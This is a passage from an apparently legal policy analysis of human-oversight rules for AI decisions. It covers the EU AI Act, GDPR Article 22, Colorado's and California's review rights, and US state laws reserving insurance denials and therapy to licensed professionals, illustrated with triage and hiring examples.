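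The division fits automation bias less well. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act explicitly requires only the provider to enable awareness of the bias, although the bias arises at the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital controls the workload, training, working environment and whether anyone answers for a bad outcome, all of which can affect how readily a nurse accepts a ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read the two articles together, so that a deployer must also enable awareness to the extent that it controls the causes. This reading is sensible, but the drafters did not write it into Article 26, although they could easily have done so.

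### What standards and guidelines should add

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the engineering detail that Article 14 leaves out, such as how quickly an alert must appear or how many steps an override may take. Providers don't have to follow these standards. But if a provider follows one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

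These standards are more than a year late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. A standard on quality management came out that month, but the others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

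A draft of the oversight standard is now public. Its table of contents, reproduced in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's national standards institute, is much more concrete than Article 14. The draft distinguishes between review after the event, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has sections on reaction time, overload and systems that act too fast for a person to intervene. Another section covers limits on the risk that remains when a provider leaves a measure to the deployer, which could stop providers from passing most of their obligations to deployers through the manual. For biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of reviewers and technical ways to block unreviewed results.

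According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, but a copy cost at least €105.20. That is a small sum for a software company, but a strange amount to charge for a document that may largely determine what a law requires in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests can capture the writing of standards. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

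The Commission is also writing guidelines, which explain how it interprets the Act but do not bring the same legal presumption. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, more than three months late. They cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on how to comply will follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). A hospital could not use them to find out how many minutes a nurse needs.

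Some national authorities have issued interim guidance to use until the European standards arrive. For example, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) offers practical recommendations from Spain's AI supervisor. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists an international draft, but following that draft would not by itself give a provider the presumption of compliance.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

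If the woman with the aching jaw arrived at the hospital today, neither the hospital nor the provider would be breaching Article 14 or Article 26, because neither article would apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, a delay of sixteen months, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

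Legislators argued that, because standards and national authorities were running late, keeping the old date would have added more in compliance costs than it was worth. This argument is reasonable for the provider, which might have to pay for the work twice if it redesigned its triage screen in 2026 and a standard then required a different override. Hospitals would also have to retrain their nurses.

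The argument for delay is weaker for deployers, because a hospital doesn't need a European standard to let nurses move a patient up the queue. Legislators could have delayed only the design rules and kept the original date for the duty to appoint competent overseers with real authority. Overseers depend on the provider's instructions, which would not yet have existed in the required form, but a hospital can train its staff with the manual it has.

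In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities worried about how the delay would affect fundamental rights while AI was developing so quickly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reported in November that civil society groups have since urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026).

The delay also increases the number of products that may never have to comply. The exemption for systems already on the market covers a whole model, including copies sold later. If the provider lawfully sells one copy of its triage software in November 2027, it can still sell the same model in 2029 without meeting Article 14, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. (The 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems still applies.) The exemption extends to deployers, so a private hospital that bought the software in 2029 might owe no duty under Article 26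 either. Many products will lose the exemption because most software changes often. But providers still have a reason to put off a major safety redesign if it would bring their product under the Act.

Other amendments could narrow the oversight duty for regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can limit the Act's requirements, potentially including Article 14, because a product's own safety rules give equal or better protection. The Act's requirements will not apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. The level of protection is supposed to stay the same, but whether a factory worker gets an equally good stop button will depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

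The amending law also weakened a general duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 will set a stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems, but until December 2027 only the weaker duty applies to the hospital.

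### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires AI businesses to provide human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes certain uses in health care, hiring and lending. This duty is a short item in a list in Article 34 that also covers risk management, explanations, user protection and record-keeping. Unlike EU law, the act doesn't list what an overseer must be able to do. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

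The Korean duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Those who receive the products are "users", which might include a hospital that buys triage software for its own nurses. If so, the software company would owe the duty of human supervision even though it doesn't employ the nurses or set their hours. The EU avoids this problem by placing a separate duty on deployers.

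Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in effect since March 2026, is closer to the EU model. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them and intervene, and deployers must preserve the ability to intervene during use. Existing systems get extra time to comply, with the longest period for those in health care, education and finance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with less specific requirements for human involvement in AI-driven decisions.

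### Why start with the design

The best argument for the EU approach is that a product's design limits what its overseers can do. Even a nurse with excellent judgment can't use an override that doesn't exist or allow for a weakness nobody has disclosed. A hospital can improve its training and staffing but usually can't rewrite the software, so a law that addressed only hospitals would leave some failures that nobody has a legal duty to fix.

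Fixing a problem in the design is also cheap, because the provider can spread the cost across its customers. If a better override costs the provider €300,000 and it has 600 hospital customers, the cost is €500 per hospital. No single hospital would pay €300,000 for the change, and 600 of them would find it difficult to organise a joint request.

Market pressure alone may not produce a better override. The people who choose hospital software see it in a sales demonstration, while nurses on a night shift need the override, and patients have no say in the choice. A legal requirement keeps a provider that spends money on oversight from losing sales to a cheaper competitor that leaves it out.

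The approach also makes providers share what they know. The provider has tested the software on thousands of past cases, so it is in the best position to learn that the software under-ranks heart attacks without chest pain. The hospital can't plausibly claim ignorance of a warning in the manual, and a provider that leaves the warning out can't easily blame the hospital for missing the problem. Before the first patient arrived, the provider and the hospital would know much of what the AI Act required of each, whereas under the Missouri and Ohio bills a court would have had to decide who should have done what.

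All this depends on the overseer using the tools that the provider supplies, and critics doubt that Article 14 does enough to ensure it.

### Whether Article 14 sets a level of performance

Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be *able* to do. A nurse could have a one-tap override, a clear manual and a certificate in automation bias, and still accept every ranking. The technical documentation must state how accurate the provider expects the software to be, but Article 14 does not require an estimate of how accurate the nurse and the software will be together.

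Langer and colleagues suggest that a checklist based on the article might cover whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to trust the AI too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The hospital could tick every box without finding out whether its nurses had ever caught a mistake. Langer and colleagues warn that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could justify its choices afterwards as the best available. Small companies without compliance departments, meanwhile, couldn't be sure that any arrangement was good enough.

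Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the automation-bias duty as a duty to display a notice. They also offer the best reply to this criticism, which is that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system *effectively*. Effectiveness is therefore the legal standard, and a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not met it. This reading of the text is persuasive. It would let a regulator tell the triage provider that a warning every nurse dismisses without reading does not meet the standard.

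It is hard to decide how effective oversight must be. Suppose the software ranks 20 seriously ill patients too low each week, and the provider tests two versions of the screen. With a prominent warning, nurses correctly move up 15 of the 20, but they also move up 120 patients who could safely have waited. With a plainer screen, they correctly move up 9 and unnecessarily move up 15. The first version catches more errors but makes other sick people wait behind the 120. Which is better depends on how dangerous those extra waits are, and Article 14 gives no method for deciding.

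The article may even lead providers to encourage too many overrides, because automation bias is the only bias it mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a provider could protect itself by encouraging overseers to doubt the system, while the deployer and the people subject to the decisions would suffer the consequences of false overrides.

A single performance threshold for all high-risk systems would not work either, because it is hard to score an overseer on decisions where nobody agrees on the right answer, as is the case for some of them. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring. A provider treats its software as fair if it selects women for interview at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, which is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer's overseer may look at the candidates and decide the selection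 was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's threshold.

Triage is easier to score, because the hospital usually learns within hours or days who was having a heart attack. The lack of a universal threshold therefore doesn't justify leaving testable systems untested. Langer and colleagues describe one kind of test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Such studies need specialists, and results from one hospital may not hold in another, or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the checklist leaves real doubt.

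Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements could change as the evidence does. They doubt that standards bodies will want to require an experiment for every high-risk system. The draft oversight standard has a section on testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14's reference to being "aware" of it. If the final version makes such tests a condition of compliance, much of the criticism will no longer apply where providers follow it. A provider with 600 hospital customers could probably afford to test its software in a few typical emergency departments, but most of the hospitals could not afford such a study themselves.

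## The case for a right to human review of decisions

The EU's product rules and the Missouri bills put duties on the companies that make and run AI systems. Data protection law and Colorado's new act also give rights to the people affected by the systems' decisions. Under certain conditions, someone who gets an unfavorable decision can have a human review it.

Suppose a woman in Denver who has run a warehouse night shift for four years applies for a supervisor's job that requires twelve months' experience. The employer's software misreads the dates on her CV, credits her with four months and scores her 38 out of 100. A recruiter sees the score, rejects her without opening the CV, and does the same to 200 other applicants.

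The applicant could clear up the mistake in one sentence if she knew about it and could reach someone with the power to change the result. A right to human review is supposed to make that possible.

### Article 22 and the token gesture

In the EU, the applicant would start with Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble names online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The EU's data protection authorities read the right as a prohibition, so it would protect the applicant even if she didn't object.

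Three exceptions allow an employer to automate the decision: it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

The authorities' 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with about 200 would struggle to argue that, because a recruiter could read them all in a week or two.

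Under the guidelines, an employer can't escape Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the software's results. Human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture", and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. The recruiter in the example made the final click and may have had the authority to disagree, but never looked at the CV, so the decision would probably still count as solely automated.

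### The SCHUFA ruling

Often one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor SCHUFA score. When the person asked SCHUFA for details of the data behind the score, it gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

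The court disagreed. It held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would apply to the lender but not the agency, and the lender would not have the information needed to explain the score. In a later case, in February 2025, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result, and that giving them a complicated formula is not enough.

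Suppose that a separate company had scored the warehouse applicant on its own account and sold the result to the employer. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the scoring company would be making an automated decision if the employer relied on it heavily. That is useful for finding the error, since the scoring company knows how it read the dates. But it splits the remedy in two. The scoring company can correct the score but can't offer an interview, while the employer can offer an interview but may be unable to correct the score. (If the scoring company merely processed CVs on the employer's instructions, the employer would remain responsible for the whole decision.)

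The ruling also does not define "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is easy to classify, but an employer that interviews a third of its low-scoring applicants is much harder.

Article 22 has not changed since. In their early draft, the member states dropped the amendment that would have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The amendment would have greatly helped the employer with 200 applications.

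### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has moved further from the original article. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, without fitting them into one of the three exceptions. In return, organisations must tell people about these decisions, let people comment on and challenge them, and allow human intervention. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

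A British applicant would have these rights only if the recruiter had no meaningful involvement in the decision. In AI guidance written under the earlier law, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said that reviewers should take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They should weigh that recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. Staff training is also essential under the guidance.

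A recruiter who looked only at the score would fail this test. The test is sensible, but a court could be more lenient than the regulator.

### Colorado's five conditions

The Colorado General Assembly wrote the most detailed definition of human review in any general US statute on automated decisions. If an applicant asks for reconsideration after an adverse outcome, the employer must appoint a reviewer who meets five conditions.

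The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. An assistant who can only forward a complaint to the head of recruitment does not qualify.

The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The act doesn't define "primary evidence", but in hiring it presumably means the CV, work samples and interview notes. Rereading the score of 38 would not be enough. Because the duty covers only available evidence, the reviewer probably doesn't have to contact every former employer.

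The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review. The act lets the employer decide what the training covers and how long it lasts, subject to the attorney general's rules.

**The reviewer must not default to the software's output.** They may agree with it, but only after considering the case. This condition is the closest the act comes to regulating automation bias. It is also the hardest to check, because a reviewer who reads the CV and agrees with the software will record the same result as one who accepts the output without reading the CV.

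The reviewer needs to know what the software is for, its material limitations, the categories of data it uses and the principal factors behind the output. If the software is known to misread unusual date formats, the reviewer should know that before opening the CV. Developers must disclose known limitations and, where applicable, supply instructions for human review, but no one has to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

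The right is heavily qualified, because the employer owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not explain. An employer could argue that reviewing a rejected application for a temporary job costs more than it is worth, and without further rules the applicant would have little idea whether the argument was right.

### What the draft rules added

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027. The first full draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, dates from August 2026. According to the department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*, the rules were meant to clarify when review is "meaningful" and when it is commercially reasonable.

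The August draft added a requirement that the reviewer be independent, which the act does not mention. Whenever feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or anyone who worked under that person. Upper management could not influence the result, and the employer had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. These additions are useful because a recruiter who reviews their own decision to reject an applicant has an obvious reason to uphold it.

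The draft also required reviewers to understand the subject well enough for the stakes involved. Their training had to cover objectivity, the information the system uses and how to recognise when more evidence would help. The employer had to acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The answer had to give reasons specific to the applicant's evidence, so a letter repeating how the software generally works was not enough. The employer had to keep a record of who reviewed the case, when they did so, what evidence they used and why they reached their conclusion.

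On commercial reasonableness, the Colorado Department of Law proposed to weigh seven factors:

- the type of review required
- the size of the harm
- whether the harm can be reversed
- how much the primary evidence would add
- the company's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review
- whether qualified reviewers are available

The draft required the company to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. It presumed that review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing.

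A rejected job application may not qualify for that presumption, but the warehouse applicant still has a good case, because checking her CV would take five minutes and settle the matter. If she argued that the software systematically undervalued night work, the employer might need a technical audit. A company with 40 employees could plausibly refuse to pay $30,000 for one.

Two of the draft's provisions appeared to conflict. One barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review, while the other allowed a review to consist of repairing the system and running the process again. They are compatible if the ban applies only to the reviewer's own judgment, but the draft didn't make that clear.

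An example about a shop's credit card is more troubling. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, without examining the underlying evidence. This is efficient and may be harmless for a fixed threshold, but it fits poorly with the act's requirement to consider primary evidence. An employer could use the same reasoning to check only its software and not read the applicant's CV.

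The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. A reversal shows that the reviewer had real power, but not that the reviewer was right. A careful review that upholds a correct rejection deserves as much credit.

### The October hearing and the adopted rules

The department planned to publish a revised draft by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The draft appeared on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) considered the draft's review rule more prescriptive than the act.

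At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries also complained that the draft rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups thought the rules were too lenient. A lawyer for EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

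The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, six weeks before the act takes effect, but they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reported that they keep the 10-day and 45-day limits and the ban on AI assistance in the review. A court order in xAI's lawsuit has also put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's decision, so employers may have more time than the January date suggests.

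### One rejected application, step by step

Colorado counts job applicants as consumers. If the act is in force when the warehouse applicant applies on 1 February 2027, it covers the software's score because the score influenced the rejection.

The employer has to give notice before it uses the software. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough, so the applicant may well scroll past it. She receives the rejection on 10 February.

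The employer then has thirty days, until 12 March, to send her a disclosure in plain language. The disclosure must describe the decision and the software's role in it, explain her rights and tell her how to get more information. Under the August draft, it would also have to include her score and the main reasons for the rejection.

The wording of those reasons matters a great deal. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* includes a comment on the October draft from Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, who points out that "employment information" gives an applicant nothing to investigate. An applicant who is told that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve will see the problem immediately.

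She has two ways to respond, and would be wise to use both. The first is to correct the data. The employer can ask for documents, so she sends payslips covering four years. The act lets her correct the four-month figure because it is a fact, but not the score of 38, because the right excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The August draft closed most of that gap by requiring the employer to repeat the decision with the corrected data, and send her the result, if she asked for reconsideration.

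The second is to request human review. If she does so on 20 March, the employer must acknowledge the request by 30 March and finish the review by 4 May. A trained reviewer opens the CV, compares it with the payslips, sees that the software misread the dates and overrides the rejection.

By then 83 days have passed since the rejection, and the employer has probably hired somebody else. A more cautious applicant, who takes each step only after the last one has finished, might wait 120 days, because the August draft gives an employer 30 days to send the disclosure, 45 to answer a request for her data and 45 to complete a review.

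The draft required employers to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but it did not specify whether that meant holding a vacancy open. It also defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, so an employer that had filled the job might argue that a meaningful review was no longer possible. It would be better to interview the applicant for the next vacancy, although the draft did not expressly require that either.

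The software may also have misread dates for some of the other 200 applicants, and the reviewer now has good reason to suspect it did. But the act gives a right of review to each person who asks, and its review provisions do not require the employer to recheck everyone else.

### The same application in California

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a human counts as involved only if they meet three conditions:

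1. They know how to interpret and use the system's output.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The recruiter fails the second condition by ignoring the CV, so the regulations would apply if the employer is large enough, for example if its annual revenue is above roughly $28 million. Colorado has no such threshold.

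For most significant decisions, a covered business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The opt-out is stronger than anything in Colorado's act, because people can use it before the software makes a mistake. But in hiring, an employer needn't offer either option if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

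Whether the exception applies here depends on what it means for a tool to "work". The employer would cite the tool's accuracy across all applicants, while the applicant would cite her CV. If the employer won, she could still learn how the software processed her information and what output it produced, but these regulations would give her no right to a human appeal.

| Test | Authority | Information | Training | Independence | Timing |
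|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | Can change the decision | All relevant data | Competence required | Not specified | Intervention on request; reply normally due within a month |
| UK 2025 act, with the regulator's earlier guidance | Can go against the recommendation | Input data and other relevant factors | Expected | Not specified | Intervention on request |
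| Colorado's act | Can approve, modify or override | Primary evidence, plus the system's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | Required | Must not default to the output | After an adverse outcome; no deadline for the review |
| Colorado's August 2026 draft rules | No steering by upper management or retaliation | Adds subject knowledge matched to the stakes | Covers objectivity, the system and the subject | Not the original decision-maker or a subordinate, if feasible | Acknowledge in 10 days, finish in 45 |
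| California's definition of human involvement | Can make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Must know how to interpret the output | Not specified | Before the decision |

Colorado's definition sets a standard for human review after a decision has been made. The European, British and Californian tests mainly determine whether a human took a real part in the first decision, and an organisation that passes them owes the applicant less afterwards. An employer in California that wants to avoid appeals therefore has a reason to review the first decision properly.

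### Why a second look on request is worth having

The applicant usually knows things that the software and the recruiter don't. She can explain a gap in her work history or supply a missing licence. A reviewer who checks every file in advance sees only what is in it, so if the file is wrong, even a careful reviewer may confirm the mistake.

Her objection also makes the reviewer's job easier. A recruiter with 200 files and no complaints has little reason to doubt any particular score, but an applicant who writes "I have four years' experience, and here are my payslips" shows the reviewer exactly where to look. Having a specific reason to disagree with the score would probably weaken automation bias, although a hurried reviewer could still skim the letter and confirm the result.

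A right to human review also takes little staff time. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, reviewing all 201 rejections would take about 150 hours. If ten people ask for a review, the employer needs seven and a half hours, spent on cases where somebody suspects a mistake.

Supporters of these rights also care about dignity. They argue that people who lose a job or a loan are owed reasons they can understand and a chance to answer them, even if the decision is correct. Giving an applicant a score of 38 treats them as a collection of data points, and there is something humiliating about being unable to argue with it. Better software would not remove this objection, because the applicant would still have no one to talk to.

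This argument is persuasive for serious decisions, but it does not show that a human has to make every initial decision. Some applicants might prefer a fast automated answer with a good appeal process over a slow answer from a human. The argument also gives little support to a review in which a stranger spends thirty seconds on the file and sends a standard letter, since the applicant still hasn't had a hearing.

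### How many people ask

The main objection is that few people use these rights. Even an applicant who spots the mistake has to spend an evening assembling documents for a job that may already be gone, and she may worry that complaining will hurt her chances next time. The August draft prohibited retaliation, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove it.

There are no figures yet for Colorado's act because it hasn't taken effect. The best figures come from American health insurance, where appeals are long established. Those figures cover denials whether or not AI was involved.

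The health research organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests for advance approval that insurers denied in 2023 under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme mainly for older people. The insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. In the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

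The Medicare figures do not mean that four in five denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some insurers reverse a denial only because the doctor has sent a missing document. But out of every 100 denials, only about 12 led to an appeal, and nearly 10 of those to a reversal. If just one in ten of the other 88 was also wrong, review on request missed nearly half of the mistakes, and almost nine patients went without care that an appeal might have secured.

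People who do not appeal are also unlikely to be a random group, because appealing is easier for those with free time, good English and a doctor or lawyer willing to help. A right to review that applies only on request may therefore give the least help to people with the fewest alternatives.

More specific disclosures would help with part of this. The warehouse applicant is much more likely to object if the employer tells her it counted four months of experience than if it mentions only "employment information". A legislature could also require an employer to recheck similar cases when a review finds a fault in the software, so that one applicant's complaint would help the other 200.

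When a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse, a review may come too late even if the right to it is well designed. A patient who needs treatment this week cannot wait 45 days for an answer, so there is a stronger case for having a qualified person decide before a denial takes effect.

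## The case for reserving some decisions to qualified people

Some laws let AI help with a decision but allow only certain people, usually licensed professionals, to make it. Most of these laws concern health care.

### What California requires of health insurers

In California, the insurance employee could not legally have clicked to deny the stroke patient more time in the clinic without being a licensed clinician competent in the medical issues. This rule was already law before the legislature considered regulating AI, according to *SB 1120* (2024), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

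SB 1120 added a rule that an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the copy of the act in AGORA, an online archive (*California SB 1120*, 2024). The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A physician who signed off on a decision without opening the file would therefore also break the law.

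The insurer must decide most requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours. When it refuses, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. The stroke patient was already in the clinic, so care could not have stopped until the treating doctor knew of the refusal and had agreed to a suitable plan.

The act is looser about approvals. An insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request, and software probably can too. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, but it refers back to the rule on denials. The difference makes sense, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can lead to an injury such as a broken hip. But approvals can sometimes do harm too. Insurers also use these reviews to steer patients away from unproven treatments, as the Kansas Legislative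 Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) points out.

The California Department of Insurance issued guidance in May 2025, titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management*. It mostly repeats the act, and reminds insurers that they must open their tools to inspection and periodically review the tools' accuracy. It does not set a minimum time for a clinician's review or a maximum caseload.

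### How other states word the rule

RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, and more than a dozen that now have one. The states agree that a human should make the final decision on a denial, but the wording of their laws differs in ways that could matter in court.

| Law | What AI may do | What AI may not do | In force |
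|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Analyse requests and recommend a result | Deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | Administrative support and fraud detection | Make a denial, "wholly or partly" | Enacted 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Assist, if the insurer discloses it | Be the sole basis for a denial | Enacted 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Assist a physician | Replace the physician's own review | July 2026 |
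| Iowa HF 2635 | Carry out the first review | Be the sole basis for a denial, and a qualified reviewer must decide | July 2026 |
| Utah SB 319 | Assist, if the insurer discloses it | Dictate the reviewer's judgment | January 2027 |
| Georgia's 2026 act | Automate tasks and take part in decisions | Issue a denial without a licensed provider's approval | January 2027 |

A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a decision is the weakest wording, because an insurer could argue that anything else in the file was a second basis. Iowa's legislature closed most of that loophole by requiring a qualified reviewer to make the final decision.

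Texas has the strictest wording. It bans automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly", as quoted by the AMA, the largest association of American doctors. If a Texas doctor glances at a file and follows the software's recommendation, the software has arguably made part of the decision, though the insurer would reply that the doctor made all of it. A cautious insurer might avoid this dispute by hiding the recommendation from the doctor, which would also remove the main source of automation bias.

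Arizona and Utah require independent medical judgment. According to Fox News, Julie Willoughby, who sponsored Arizona's law, wanted denials to come from someone with "the training and ethical duty to put patients first". That describes a good reviewer, but checking whether a reviewer judged independently is as hard as under Colorado's rule against defaulting to the AI's output.

State insurance laws generally don't cover Medicare Advantage, which many stroke patients have. Federal rules that have applied to these plans since January 2024 allow AI to assist, but insurers must base each medical necessity decision on the individual patient's circumstances, and a clinician with suitable expertise must review it.

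Few insurers report using AI for denials. In a 2025 survey of 93 insurance companies, 68% of those selling individual major medical plans used AI to approve treatment in advance or were exploring it, the Kansas Legislative Research Department reports, but only 12% said the same about denials. The laws may forbid something rare, or insurers may not count an AI recommendation to deny treatment as a denial if a doctor clicks to approve it afterwards. That practice most needs attention.

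### Therapy and hospital care

Illinois went further in 2025 by reserving all therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and supplementary support, such as preparing notes, but they remain responsible for the result. AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself, and it may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

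Colorado and Maine passed laws in 2026 that draw heavily on the Illinois framework, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Vermont's more permissive law lets mental health professionals use AI tools that comply with the federal health privacy law if the professionals review and approve the services.

A ban on AI therapy conversations is defensible because a therapist can't approve each sentence a chatbot says to a client in a live conversation, whereas a doctor can check a denial of coverage before the insurer sends it. But the ban hurts people who can't find or afford a therapist and might have preferred a chatbot to nothing.

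California extended the idea to medical care generally in September 2026. The act (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026) bars hospitals and clinics from using AI to perform by itself any clinical function that legally requires a licence, and requires them to take reasonable steps to let licensed staff exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) lists the California Nurses Association as the bill's sponsor and the board's own position as neutral. If the triage nurse had worked in California after the act took effect, the hospital would have struggled to justify a policy that stopped the nurse from moving a patient with a suspected heart attack up the queue.

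### Missouri's clauses on licensed professionals

The last version of Missouri's SB 1012 would have set a similar rule for licensed professionals in regulated services. They could have used AI, but they would have had to exercise independent professional judgment and keep final authority over every diagnosis, recommendation or decision within their practice. The rule would have applied even if an AI system had prepared the work, and it expressly included prescription renewals.

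According to the summary by the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research, failing to exercise independent judgment was a ground for discipline in itself. If a doctor had signed 80 AI-prepared renewals in ten minutes without reading them, the licensing board could have acted even if all 80 were correct. A patient suing for negligence, by contrast, would have had to show an injury.

If a renewal had caused harm, the doctor would have been as liable as if no AI had been involved. A doctor who relied unreasonably on the system could not have shifted any of the blame onto it. Because the bill ruled out new civil liability, its discipline clause was probably the most significant addition for professionals, but the clause failed with the rest of the bill.

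### Physical systems and trained overseers

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 would have required human approval when state agencies use AI to run critical infrastructure or control access to it. According to AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), the final text, from July 2025, required a human to watch the system in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. It also required each agency to put at least one employee in charge of oversight, with annual training, and to assess its systems every year.

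Under an important exception, an agency could review the system's actions periodically instead of approving them in advance if its own oversight staff decided that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive". The bill did not specify how often these reviews had to happen. An earlier version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025), had exempted existing systems from both approval and monitoring if a pause would destabilise them. The later text was better because it still required monitoring.

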